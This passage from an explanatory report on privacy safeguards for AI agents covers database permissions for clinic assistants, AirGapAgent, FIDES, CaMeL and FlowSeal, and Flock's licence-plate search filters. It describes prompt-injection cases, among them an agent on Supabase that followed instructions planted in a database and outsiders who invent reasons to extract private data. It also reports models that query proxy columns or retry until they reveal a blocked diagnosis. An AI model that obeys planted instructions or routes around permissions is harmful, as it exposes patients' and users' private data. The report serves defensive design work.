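`describe_entities` also leaves out fields that the role may not use. As the tests with GPT-5-mini showed, a model that can't see a forbidden column may query something else instead of refusing. The assistant's instructions should therefore tell it what to do when no listed field fits the question.

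The server uses silent filtering for rows. A policy such as "the record's clinician is the signed-in user" becomes an extra condition in the SQL. `aggregate_records` applies it too, so the misleading average from 1974 can still occur. If Dr Brandt asks for the average age of the clinic's patients, the tool returns 58.3, the average for Brandt's own three patients, instead of 48.6, the average of all five ages in the table. The assistant can avoid the error by saying "the average age of your own patients", but only if somebody has told it about the policy.

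### Questions that need a view first

The tools rule out some questions that a model could answer by writing its own SQL. `read_records` works on one table or view at a time, so it can't perform a join. Suppose the clinic keeps invoices in a separate table and the clerk asks which of Dr Brandt's March patients haven't paid. A developer first has to create a view that combines visits with invoices, or write a stored procedure. Without either, the agent could read both tables and match the rows itself, but this would put far more personal data into its context and make mistakes more likely.

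Other complex questions remain possible. Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026) gives examples such as finding the customer with the highest revenue over a year and finding the regions that averaged more than $2 million a quarter. Each takes a single call, with filters, groups and a threshold. They work because the example tables already hold the customer's name or the region beside the revenue. A question such as "Which patients are older than average?" takes two calls, one to calculate the average and one to filter by it.

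Having to prepare views is partly an advantage when the data is personal. A developer who combines visits with invoices must choose the new view's columns, and can leave out the diagnosis before anyone asks for it. However, the tools don't hide proxies for sensitive data, and `read_records` will still show the clerk which doctor Keller saw.

Microsoft's row policies apply to reading, updating and deleting but not to running a stored procedure, so a procedure that lists unpaid invoices has to restrict the rows itself. A clinic that switches to stored procedures because it needs joins could lose its row filter without noticing.

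A column grant would protect `diagnosis` equally well from SQL that a model wrote freely, so fixed query tools are not essential for keeping a column secret. They mainly make queries more predictable and offer a way to add role rules without changing the database's own permissions. However, the database may then have no rules of its own if the server's rules are wrong.

### Whose account runs the query

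Database permissions apply to the account that opens the connection. If the clerk connects under her own account, the column grant blocks her query. But her assistant may connect under an account shared by all users, which needs access to everything any of them may see, including the diagnoses that clinicians need. The database then receives the query about Keller from an account with full permission, with no indication that a billing clerk asked, and returns "HIV".

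By default, SQL MCP Server checks the user's token and applies its own role rules, then connects to the database with its own credentials, as Microsoft explains in its documentation on sign-in. This is safe as long as the role rules are right, but one mistake in them exposes whatever the server's account can read. Using the server's credentials also weakens the audit trail. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) notes that the database's log names the server or its account as the operator, not the person who asked.

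In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated that an over-privileged agent connected to a database on Supabase, a database platform, could leak private data. An outsider stored text containing instructions in the database, and a developer's agent read the text and followed them. The database had row-level security, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) points out that these rules remained in force but the agent was operating at a higher privilege. The rules therefore barely restricted it. Supabase had also added warnings to query results, telling the model not to obey commands inside them. The warnings reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak of this kind.

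The usual remedy is to pass the user's identity through to the database. Microsoft calls its version On-Behalf-Of authentication, and for the clerk it would work like this:

1. The clerk signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and receives a token.
2. Her assistant sends the token to SQL MCP Server with its request.
3. The server exchanges the token for another one that the database accepts and that still identifies her.
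4. The server connects to the database as the clerk. The database applies her permissions and records her name in its log.

The column grant now works again, even if the server's role rules are misconfigured. Oracle has a similar arrangement, where the same SQL query returns different rows depending on who has signed in.

Microsoft's version works only with Microsoft SQL databases and Entra ID. The clinic also has to turn off caching, because the server might otherwise give one user a result saved for another, and the server has to keep separate connections for each user. A simpler option is for the server to send facts about the user, such as an identifier, to SQL Server, which filters the rows using its own row-level security. Microsoft distinguishes this from the policies that Data API builder itself turns into query conditions. The database still relies on the server to identify the user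 correctly.

Passing on the user's identity limits an agent to what that user may see, which protects patients from a billing clerk's assistant but not from an administrator's. It would have done little in the Supabase demonstration if the developer's own account could read everything. Supabase therefore advises developers to connect agents to test databases or anonymised copies, never to live customer data. That works for building software, but a clinic's assistant has to answer questions about real patients, so the clinic's staff need accounts with narrow permissions.

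### Keeping the permissions right

In Data API builder, a clinic with ten roles and forty tables could need up to 400 permission entries, which someone has to maintain. Microsoft's *Role inheritance in Data API builder* describes how specific roles can inherit the permissions of broader ones, which shortens the list and saves work. Inheritance also spreads mistakes, because a table accidentally opened to anonymous users becomes open to every role that inherits from the anonymous role.

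Tables in Data API builder have no permissions by default, which is the safe choice. Once a table is in the configuration, though, agents can use it under the same role rules as any other application unless the clinic excludes it. A clinic that already uses Data API builder for its appointment website gets the agent tools when it upgrades, and should check whether permissions that made sense behind a fixed web page still make sense for an agent that can filter and sort freely. The server can also inspect the database at each start and build its configuration automatically. Nixon (2026), in *My Favorite Undocumented Feature in SQL MCP Server*, recommends starting it with no configuration file. That is convenient for a trial, but it skips the step where somebody decides what agents may see.

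A permission protects only the columns that somebody has recognised as sensitive. An old system might store diagnoses in a column named `code_2`, which the database will treat like any other column of numbers. Listing the permitted columns is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because columns that nobody has considered stay inaccessible. It is also less convenient, because somebody has to add each harmless new column to the list before it can be queried.

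Free text is harder to protect with column permissions. Suppose the clinic adds a `billing_note` column, which the clerk needs because it contains remarks such as "send the invoice to her office". Eventually somebody will write "HIV follow-up, don't post anything to her home". A column grant applies to the whole column, so it can't allow the first note and block the second. The clinic could close the column and lose the useful remarks, or replace it with fixed fields such as a preferred address. It could also have a model remove medical details from the notes. This again relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, but the clinic can run the model in advance and give the clerk access only to the cleaned copy. The model never sees the clerk's question, so she can't influence what it removes.

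The assistant also has to handle failed queries. Some failures are accidents, as when the model counts Keller's visits with `COUNT(diagnosis)` instead of `COUNT(*)`, and the assistant should then try again. But a permission error doesn't show whether a permitted version of the query exists, as Fei and colleagues point out, so the model has to work that out. It should also explain the refusal in its own words, because raw error messages can contain table and column names, which Microsoft warns can reveal how the system works.

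Retrying can also reveal protected information indirectly. If the database rejects the query for Keller's diagnosis, the model may query the `clinician` column instead and reply that Keller attends the HIV service. The clerk could then infer the diagnosis without having to think of the proxy herself. The application could prevent this by not retrying when the forbidden column holds what the user asked for, but recognising that case again requires a model's judgement.

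## AirGapAgent and other designs that withhold data from the agent

The clinic can close its `diagnosis` column to the billing clerk because her job never requires it. A personal assistant that acts for one user can't rely on job roles. Suppose Maria Keller, one of the clinic's patients, has an AI assistant that holds her whole profile, including her phone number, home address, allergies, illnesses and religion. The assistant should tell a doctor's office about her HIV and a restaurant about her peanut allergy, but a film recommendation service needs neither. Whether a field is private depends on who is asking and why. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity similarly defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the situation.

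The assistant also deals with outside parties on her behalf, and an outsider who wants more information than the task requires can invent circumstances that make sharing it seem appropriate. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) argues that this is harder to defend against than requests for dangerous information. A model can learn never to give out a bomb recipe, but the same kind of rule wouldn't work for an illness, because the model should mention it in some conversations.

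### Choosing the data before the conversation

AirGapAgent, which this team at Google designed, decides what to share before the outsider has written anything. For a restaurant booking, it would work like this:

1. Keller describes the task: "Book a table for two at Trattoria Roma on Friday." The system trusts this description because it comes from her.
2. A model called the minimiser reads the task, her profile and a general privacy instruction, such as to share only what the goal requires. It considers each field, gives a reason for sharing or withholding it, and outputs the fields that the task needs.
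3. A separate conversational model receives the task and those fields, but not the rest of the profile. It then talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant asks for something else, the system can put the request to Keller, who may approve that one field. The paper calls this escalation.

The design applies data minimisation, the principle that a system should collect, keep and disclose only the personal data its purpose requires. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, traces the idea of building this principle into software back to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the person's consent to the data.

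The case for the separation is easiest to see in symbols. Let t be the task, U the whole profile and q the outsider's message. The minimiser M and the conversational model A compute

U_min = M(t, U)

reply = A(q, t, U_min).

The outsider's message q does not appear in the first line, so no wording of it can change what the minimiser selects. Even if q completely deceives the conversational model, that model can reveal only what is in U_min, and anything else it says about Keller is a guess. In an ordinary assistant, the reply is A(q, t, U), so a successful deception puts the whole profile at risk.

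This argument assumes that outsiders wrote no part of t or U. That is true of a list of fields Keller filled in herself, but not of her inbox, most of which other people wrote. A minimiser that read her emails would therefore read text from outsiders.

Escalation is the weakest part of the design, and Bagdasarian and colleagues describe it without testing it. It helps when a legitimate request falls outside the task description, as when a doctor's office needs to know about Keller's exercise habits. But it also passes the outsider's request to a person who may be busy or gullible. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn that frequent requests for confirmation can tire users and leave them open to manipulation.

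### What the 2024 experiment found

Bagdasarian and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to generate profiles of 20 fictional people, each with 26 fields. They wrote eight tasks, including booking a table, attending a job interview and visiting a doctor. Gemini Ultra then labelled each field as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each task, 208 labels in all, and the researchers checked them. No field was appropriate for all eight tasks, and six were inappropriate for all of them: ethnicity, address, social security number, driver's licence number, religion and sexual orientation.

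In each trial, an outsider asked one question about one field, either plainly or with an invented justification. The researchers compared AirGapAgent with a baseline agent that held the whole profile and had instructions to protect it. The table shows how often each agent protected fields it should not share, on an easier set of multiple-choice questions covering 20 fields and six tasks.

| Model | Plain question, whole profile | Plain question, AirGapAgent | Deceptive question, whole profile | Deceptive question, AirGapAgent |
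|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 97.2% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 97.6% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 97.0% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 95.7% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

The instructions worked nearly as well as the separation when the questions were plain, but much less well when they were deceptive. On the full set of fields and tasks, Gemini Ultra protected 33% of private fields without the separation and 93% with it.

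The separation also withheld some information that the task needed. On plain questions from the easier set, Gemini Ultra answered 98.9% of appropriate questions correctly when it had the whole profile and 88.7% when it ran as AirGapAgent. GPT-4 lost less than one percentage point, but it scored 79.6% with the whole profile. Gemini Ultra had an advantage in these comparisons because it had also produced the labels.

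Scores were lower when the agent could answer in its own words. Under deceptive questions, protection on the full set was 31% without the separation and 84% with it. The 84% is probably an underestimate, because the scoring accepted only explicit refusals and counted invented answers as failures, even though they reveal nothing. For example, the minimiser removed pet ownership every time the task didn't need it, yet the agent scored only 30% on that field. It could not have read the answer in the profile, so it must have made one up.

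The experiment is also limited because each conversation had only one question, the people were fictional, and all four models are now long out of date. The successors described below changed the design and used other benchmarks, so their results don't show how current models would do on the same test.

### One field too many

AirGapAgent has a structural boundary, since the conversational model cannot read a field that it never received. But a model decides which fields fall inside the boundary, and it can decide wrongly. In the booking example, suppose the minimiser makes these choices:

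| Field | Value | Needed for the booking | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Keller | yes | yes |
| Phone number | her mobile number | yes | yes |
| Allergies | peanuts | yes | yes |
| Physical health | HIV | no | yes |
| Religion | Catholic | no | no |
| Home address | her flat in postcode 1040 | no | no |

The minimiser has let the assistant see Keller's HIV status because some illnesses restrict what a guest can eat, but that reason doesn't apply to HIV. The restaurant then asks a routine question: "Do any of your guests have allergies or health conditions?" The assistant replies that Keller has a peanut allergy and HIV, even though nobody tried to deceive it.

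The restaurant cannot get the user's home address, however it asks, because the conversational model never received it. The model was given information about her illness, though, and only its judgement keeps it from disclosing that to the restaurant, so AirGapAgent protects that field no better than an ordinary assistant would.

On the full set, the minimiser made similar mistakes, passing on about 10% of the fields it should have withheld. It never passed on medications, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation when they were private, but it wrongly passed on physical health 18% of the time, disabilities 24%, age 50% and weekly exercise hours 60%. It seems to have had more trouble with fields that many tasks legitimately need than with those that are nearly always sensitive.

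In the multiple-choice test, any field that the minimiser had removed counted as protected, so every leak involved a field that it had wrongly kept. Plain questions extracted 3.2% of private fields and deceptive ones 6.8%. The conversational model therefore revealed roughly a third of the wrongly kept fields in response to plain questions and about two-thirds in response to deceptive ones.

Even when the minimiser selects the right data to share, that data can reveal information it withheld. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address containing a person's full name can give away their gender or ethnicity. Similarly, an assistant has to mention that a guest needs a halal meal, which can reveal the guest's religion even if the minimiser has removed the religion field.

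AirGapAgent's protection also depends on the wording of the task. When it received only a broad area, such as "health care" or "recommendations", instead of the specific task, its protection against plain questions fell from 97% to 69%. For film recommendations it fell from 96% to 50%. A user can therefore change what data the agent receives by describing the task vaguely, even though an outsider can't do so by rewording a question.

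Choosing fields in advance produces a short list that can be checked before any data leaves the system. An application could show the list to Keller, who would probably notice "physical health" beside a restaurant booking. Ordinary software could also apply a few fixed rules, such as removing illnesses unless the recipient is a health service. Bagdasarian and colleagues mention rule-based minimisers only for simpler cases, arguing that nobody can write rules for every combination of data and task. A few rules for the most harmful mistakes would still be practical.

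### Sharing a vaguer version

AirGapAgent either passes on a field or withholds it. Abdelnabi, Gomaa, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* that this choice is too crude. An agent planning a trip may need to know roughly where the user lives and what she can afford, and this information is often buried in documents among details that should stay private. Their filter therefore rewrites the data before the assistant sees it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area" and an exact age with "adult".

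As in AirGapAgent, the model that rewrites the data never sees the outsider's messages. It follows rules that another model wrote for one kind of task, such as travel planning, after studying earlier conversations. A second filter converts incoming messages into fixed fields, such as a price or a star rating, and ordinary software checks each value. The filter replaces hotel names and other free text with neutral identifiers such as "hotel_3", so an outsider can still quote a price but can't use free text to persuade the assistant.

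Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both filters on simulated travel, property and insurance tasks. On average across the three areas, attempts to extract private information from GPT-5 succeeded 85% of the time without the filters and 10% with them. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 73% to 17%. In travel planning, GPT-5's rate fell from 89% to 29% with only the filter on personal data, to 21% with only the filter on messages, and to 8% with both. So limiting the data was not enough on its own, at least with this filter. The assistant still covered 96% of the required parts of a trip with both filters, compared with 97% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell more, from 91% to 87%.

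*Minim* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate apps and websites. A filter on the user's side scores each screen element by how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then keeps, blurs or removes it. In tests, the filter sent the agent only about 12% of the elements, some of them in a vaguer form.

These filters have to determine which data a task needs based on a description in ordinary language. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) still lists this as an open problem, two years after AirGapAgent.

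### Labels that travel with the data

Another group of designs, called information-flow control, lets the system hold private data but controls where each value may go. Each piece of data carries a label, anything computed from it inherits the label, and ordinary software checks the labels before the agent acts.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two labels. One lists who may read a value, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. If Keller and Dr Osei may read one document, and Keller and her sister may read another, only Keller may read a summary of both. In general, a value made from data with reader sets S₁ and S₂ gets the reader set S₁ ∩ S₂. When the agent tries to send a value to a set of recipients R, the software allows it only if

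R ⊆ S,

where S is the value's reader set. If Keller's illness carries the reader set {Keller, Dr Osei}, a message to the restaurant that contains it fails this check, however good the restaurant's reason for asking.

A separate rule blocks important actions, such as sending money, if untrusted text could have influenced the decision. With this rule alone, an agent could do very little after opening an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted content under a name such as `#read_emails_0` and shows the main model only the name. The main model can ask for a summary of the stored emails and have it sent to someone without seeing the emails or the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails. The system can restrict that model's reply to a yes or no, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.

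CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in the same year, fixes the agent's plan in advance. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. To extract something from an email or a web page, the program calls a quarantined model that has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each action, it applies rules written as code, such as one that allows a password change only if the new password came from the user.

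### What the labels guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the plan, although it can affect which planned branch the program follows. Outside text can also change a value, such as the contents of a summary, and CaMeL relies on its labels and rules to stop a changed value from doing harm. The guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it can fail when several protected agents work together, because one agent may include outside text in the instructions it gives another.

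FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means that no data flows directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. This guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If a plan contacts an HIV clinic only when the user's profile lists HIV, the contact reveals the illness even if the message contains nothing from the profile. Preventing such inferences would require forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read private data, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

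Both guarantees depend on correct labels. An email's readers are obviously its sender and recipients, but a personal profile doesn't come with a list of who may see each field. Keller's phone number should go to the restaurant but not to the film service, and next month she may deal with a company that no label mentions. For a new recipient, AirGapAgent has a model judge what data the task needs, while a label system has to refuse unless someone decides what the recipient may see.

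### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks each design completed when not under attack. They ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. A basic agent reads everything directly, including values that FIDES would hide.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
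| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

According to its paper, FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same checks. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Some of this loss is intentional, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of stored values or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, used the system better and completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

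CaMeL also reduces task performance, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described its performance as "comparable". In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial tasks that a coordinating agent divided among four specialists. Protecting every agent with CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so these losses came from having to plan without seeing the data.

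Nikolaou and colleagues did use such rules. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They didn't test an unprotected agent for comparison, but the rules blocked at least 17 tasks, and another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Better models should reduce the second kind of failure, but an overly strict rule will block even a good plan. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026), which compares its own defence with FIDES, likewise warns that overly cautious trust rules can break ordinary work without anyone noticing.

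Fixed plans also work poorly for negotiation. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume the agent can decide what to do from trusted sources such as the user's request. If a restaurant has no table on Friday and offers Saturday at nine, the agent has to let that outside message influence what it does next.

### Checking messages as they leave

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, which lets personal assistants have that kind of conversation. The user or the system first registers each sensitive record, along with its owner and permitted recipients. The agent can read the records and talk freely, while software tracks which ones it has read and intercepts every outgoing message. The software lets messages through to approved recipients and stops those to blocked ones. For anyone else, an isolated model compares the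 draft with the records and outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

In tests against deceptive outsiders, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences, all prompt-based. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record can reach an unapproved recipient unless the isolated model wrongly outputs "SAFE". That model is harder to mislead than the assistant because it never receives the conversation. However, it receives a draft that the outsider may have influenced, whereas AirGapAgent's minimiser receives nothing from the outsider.

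The two approaches could work together. Keller could label a few fields, such as an illness that may be shared only with health services. Software would then block the reply to the restaurant even if the minimiser had passed on the illness. She is unlikely to label thousands of emails by hand, so a model would still have to choose what to share from them.

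## Police camera searches filtered by reason and by race

Software can enforce an access label because it already has the facts it needs, such as who may receive a record. Whether police may search licence-plate cameras often depends on the officer's reason for searching, which the software doesn't already have. A US state may let other police forces use its cameras to find a stolen car but forbid the same search for immigration enforcement. Flock Safety, which runs a national network of these cameras, has tried to enforce such rules by asking officers for a reason and blocking certain answers.

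### One plate and the reason beside it

Flock operates more than 120,000 licence-plate readers, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. The cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and software records the plate, make, colour and details such as bumper stickers. Each police force or city can share its records with other agencies, in its own state or across the country. An officer who searches for a plate can see when and where the cameras photographed it.

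Cleveland, which has 100 of the cameras, shared its records nationally until 2026. Signal Cleveland, a local news outlet, counted nearly 8 million searches of the city's data between January and mid-May. Police in Houston and Dallas ran 9% of them.

Flock requires a reason for each search, and two reports by the news site 404 Media revealed some of those reasons. *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* described local police running searches for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* revisited a May 2025 case in which a sheriff's office searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had self-administered an abortion.

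Flock introduced a search filter on 12 June 2025, and by November it offered one to all its police customers. According to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025), if an officer gives a reason associated with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search leaves out every network that has the filter on. Flock applies the filter automatically in states whose laws clearly prohibit such searches. Elsewhere, an agency administrator has to turn it on. Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* describes the trigger as a blocked keyword.

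Let p be the plate and r the reason. The search covers the networks

N(r) = {i : network i shares with the officer, and its filter is off or r contains no blocked term}

and returns every sighting of p in N(r).

This is a structural refusal because ordinary software works out N(r) before the search runs. But the filter depends on a reason that the searcher writes and the software cannot verify, and the search does not use that reason to find the plate. The clinic's billing clerk needs a query that reads `diagnosis` however she words her question, but an officer who changes "immigration" to "investigation" runs the same plate search and now gets the sightings from every network.

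### "Investigation", "other" and "hehehe"

According to the ACLU, officers soon discovered that they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason and the search would go through. The ACLU doesn't estimate how often officers entered such reasons.

Flock later replaced the text box with a drop-down menu. Colwell, a Flock executive, told California agencies that from December 2025 every search would require an offence type, based on categories in national crime statistics. He said this would make audit reports clearer and help prevent prohibited searches. The ACLU objected that the menu merely gives police a list of acceptable purposes, from which they can choose one whether or not it is accurate.

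The menu prevents entries like "hehehe", but also more revealing ones. The digital-rights group EFF examined search logs from June 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 80 agencies had entered "roma" or a slur for Romani people as part of a reason, often without mentioning a crime. None of the thousands of agencies whose systems these searches covered appeared to have objected. EFF could find the searches only because officers had typed the reasons in their own words.

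When EFF contacted the police in Irvine, California, a representative said the entries came from an investigation into organised thefts and called them an opportunity "to use a case number or use a different term". Either change would make the log look better but would not affect who the police were searching for.

The study also shows why keywords are hard to choose. EFF removed one agency from its list because the supposed ethnic term was a person's name. It generally left out "Romanian", and it left out "traveler" unless another word made the ethnic meaning clear. A researcher can check such cases by hand, but a filter has to accept or reject each search immediately.

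Even a truthful reason may not reveal who wants the results. Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*, a series on Flock's blog, wrote that federal agencies cannot reach data in Virginia or California or use statewide and national searches. Signal Cleveland did find searches by the US Postal Inspection Service, a federal agency, in the city's January data, which a direct sharing arrangement might explain. Flock's restrictions depend on the account, so a federal agent can't avoid them by typing a different reason, but can ask a local officer to run the search. Fortune (2026) quotes a privacy advocate who calls such arrangements "side-door handshakes", and gives the example of immigration-related searches on cameras owned by school districts.

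### 163 searches in Cleveland

Cleveland turned on the immigration filter on 17 November 2025. Its logs for 28 December to 27 January still contain 163 searches with "immigration" as the reason, according to *Records show Cleveland’s Flock network used for immigration searches*, a cleveland.com article reposted by IRTF Cleveland. Two later reports give the number as 168. Many of the searches came from the Texas Department of Public Safety and Florida's fish and wildlife commission, which labelled its searches "I.C.E."

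These officers had not disguised anything, so vague reasons cannot explain why the searches appeared. The city blamed Flock, saying the company had mistakenly included drones belonging to Cleveland's fire and ambulance services in the national network for a few days. The searches reached the drones, which cannot read plates, but not the city's plate cameras. News 5 Cleveland reports that Flock and the city both say the filter was on, and Flock told Signal Cleveland that no images were shared.

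If that explanation is right, the keyword filter worked but didn't cover every device connected to the network. A clinic would have the same problem if it blocked the `diagnosis` column in one table and then connected a second table without setting permissions. Nobody outside Flock and the city appears to have confirmed it, though, and the logs don't show whether a search returned anything.

The number of searches also fits the city's account somewhat poorly. Signal Cleveland, citing cleveland.com, reports nearly 2,000 immigration searches of the city's data in 2025 before the filter, or about six a day. At that rate, 163 searches would take about 26 days, but the city says the drones were connected for only a few. Immigration searches may have become much more frequent by January, so this doesn't disprove the city's account. The dates of the individual entries would show whether they cluster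 in a few days.

Nearby cities had simpler failures. Shaker Heights had not turned on its filter. Dayton shut down its cameras after 7,100 immigration-related searches reached its network. An internal investigation found that staff had not set up the city's safeguards properly.

Cleveland has since disabled all searches by outside agencies. Its public safety director, Wayne Drummond, told the council that the city was "no longer involved in a national lookup" (WYSU, 2026). In July, the council closed a route to the city's data through a regional intelligence centre and barred Flock from disclosing that data to outsiders without a search warrant. Columbus made a similar change that month. *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (WYSU, 2026) reports that the mayor acted after a police audit found up to 15,577 searches with possible immigration-related reasons.

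Blocking outside accounts is a much stronger control than filtering reasons, because outsiders can't search no matter what reason they type. But it also blocks every legitimate outside search, so if Houston police are looking for a murder suspect's car, they now have to ask Cleveland for help or get a warrant. The block also doesn't stop Cleveland's own officers from running searches on someone else's behalf.

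### Blocked searches that leave no record

Flock says its platform "doesn't process, store, or log any prohibited queries". Keeping no record of these queries could remove the best evidence that someone has got round the filter.

Suppose an officer in another state looks for a car twice. The table shows what a city with the filter on would find in its log.

| Time | Reason the officer gives | City's cameras included? | Entry in the city's log |
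|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | immigration | no | none |
| 10:03 | investigation | yes | one search, reason "investigation" |

The log shows only the second attempt, so an auditor sees an ordinary search. If it showed the first too, the change of reason within a minute would be highly suspicious. The city also can't tell how often the filter blocks a search, or how many blocked officers try again.

How much evidence disappears depends on whether Flock discards a prohibited search entirely or only leaves the protected networks out of it. The company also says that it leaves those networks out, which implies that the search still runs elsewhere. The officer's own agency and any unprotected cities might then have a record of the first attempt, and someone who collected logs from many cities, as EFF did, could match it to a later one. If Flock discards the whole search, no such record exists. However,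 TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* quotes the agreement that officers see on Flock's login screen, which suggests that Flock does keep a record: "All queries and metadata are recorded for security and auditing purposes."

A reasonable argument against keeping blocked searches is that a record of police looking for a particular car in connection with an abortion is itself sensitive, and a court or another agency could demand it. Flock could reduce this risk by storing the account, the time and a scrambled code that is always the same for the same plate. Software could then recognise a retry without keeping a readable list of plates.

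One advantage of leaving filtered searches out of a city's log is that any entry mentioning immigration shows that something has gone wrong, as in Cleveland. This only helps if someone checks the log. Cleveland officials said they regularly audited the logs, but the immigration searches went unnoticed for months, even though looking for the word "immigration" would have found them in seconds.

Vague reasons are harder to deal with. Outside agencies were searching Cleveland's network about a million times a month, and tens of thousands of those searches had vague labels such as "other-investigation" and "other-other". Reviewing a million searches at ten seconds each would take almost 2,800 hours, the full-time work of about 17 people for that month. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that has sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, argues that such reviews cannot work when they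 are understaffed.

### Flock's defence and the August changes

Flock presents the filter as "an added line of defense", not a complete solution. Thomas argues that it improves on the usual after-the-fact compliance audits because it acts before the data leaves. That is a fair point about honest officers, whose violations a filter can prevent. A Texas officer may not know what Illinois law prohibits, and the Florida officers who typed "I.C.E." were plainly not trying to hide anything.

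A Flock spokesman also told News 5 Cleveland that the company has no contracts with ICE, and that each agency decides whether to share its data with police forces that work with ICE. This position puts the responsibility on each city, which then has to depend on how thousands of other agencies behave.

On 13 August 2026, Flock announced broader changes, which its chief executive, Langley (2026), described in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that many optional safeguards will become mandatory by 1 January 2027.

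Customers will be able to choose the offences for which outside agencies may run searches. A city could allow searches about homicide or stolen cars and block those about immigration. This replaces a list of forbidden words with a list of permitted offences, so unusual wording is less likely to let a forbidden search through. But if the officer chooses the offence from a menu, the software still can't verify that it is the real reason for the search.

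Officers will also have to enter a case code from their own agency's records system. The ACLU notes that Flock introduced this as an option in July 2025 and doubts that making it compulsory will help. But a case code, unlike a typed reason, lets a supervisor open the case file and check whether the car is connected to the case. Without that check, an officer could enter the code for a real burglary and search for an ex-wife's car. Software could do part of the checking by confirming that the case exists, is still open and concerns a permitted offence. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but WSB-TV reports that this triggers a review.

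A third change makes Flock's Audit Assistance tool mandatory. The tool flags unusual search patterns, such as an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. Techlicious reports that about a third of customer agencies had already turned it on. Flock will also lock out flagged users until an administrator reviews the activity.

These tools address misuse that a keyword filter can't catch. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of more than 50 cases in which officers searched the databases for unauthorised purposes, often to follow partners and exes. None of those officers would have had to mention immigration or abortion to run their searches. In San Jose, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. Rankin and Lauer report that Savannah's police department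 fired six employees in August over misuse it had learned of through Flock's audit function.

Flock says the number of officers caught rose after it introduced the tool. The ACLU replies that this doesn't show whether the tool catches 95% of offenders or 5%, because nobody knows how many offenders there are. Independent testers could help by planting staged misuse among real searches and counting how much of it the tool flags.

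Flock's most clearly structural change is cutting its standard retention period from 30 days to seven. Once it has deleted a sighting, no reason or case code can bring it back. The shorter period would remove about three-quarters of the stored history, but the company says roughly 90% of searches already take place within a week of the recording. Agencies can still choose a longer period, and a new "Evidence Mode" preserves data tied to a case number. The ACLU's main worry about Evidence Mode is that it might preserve everything a search touches, not only the evidence.

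Some states are setting their own rules. Lartey reports that under an order that took effect at the end of September, police in Missouri must state a "legitimate purpose" for each search, audit searches monthly and delete records within 30 days unless an active investigation needs them. The purpose requirement still relies on officers to give their reasons truthfully, but the deletion rule applies whatever they write.

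### Searching for people in plain language

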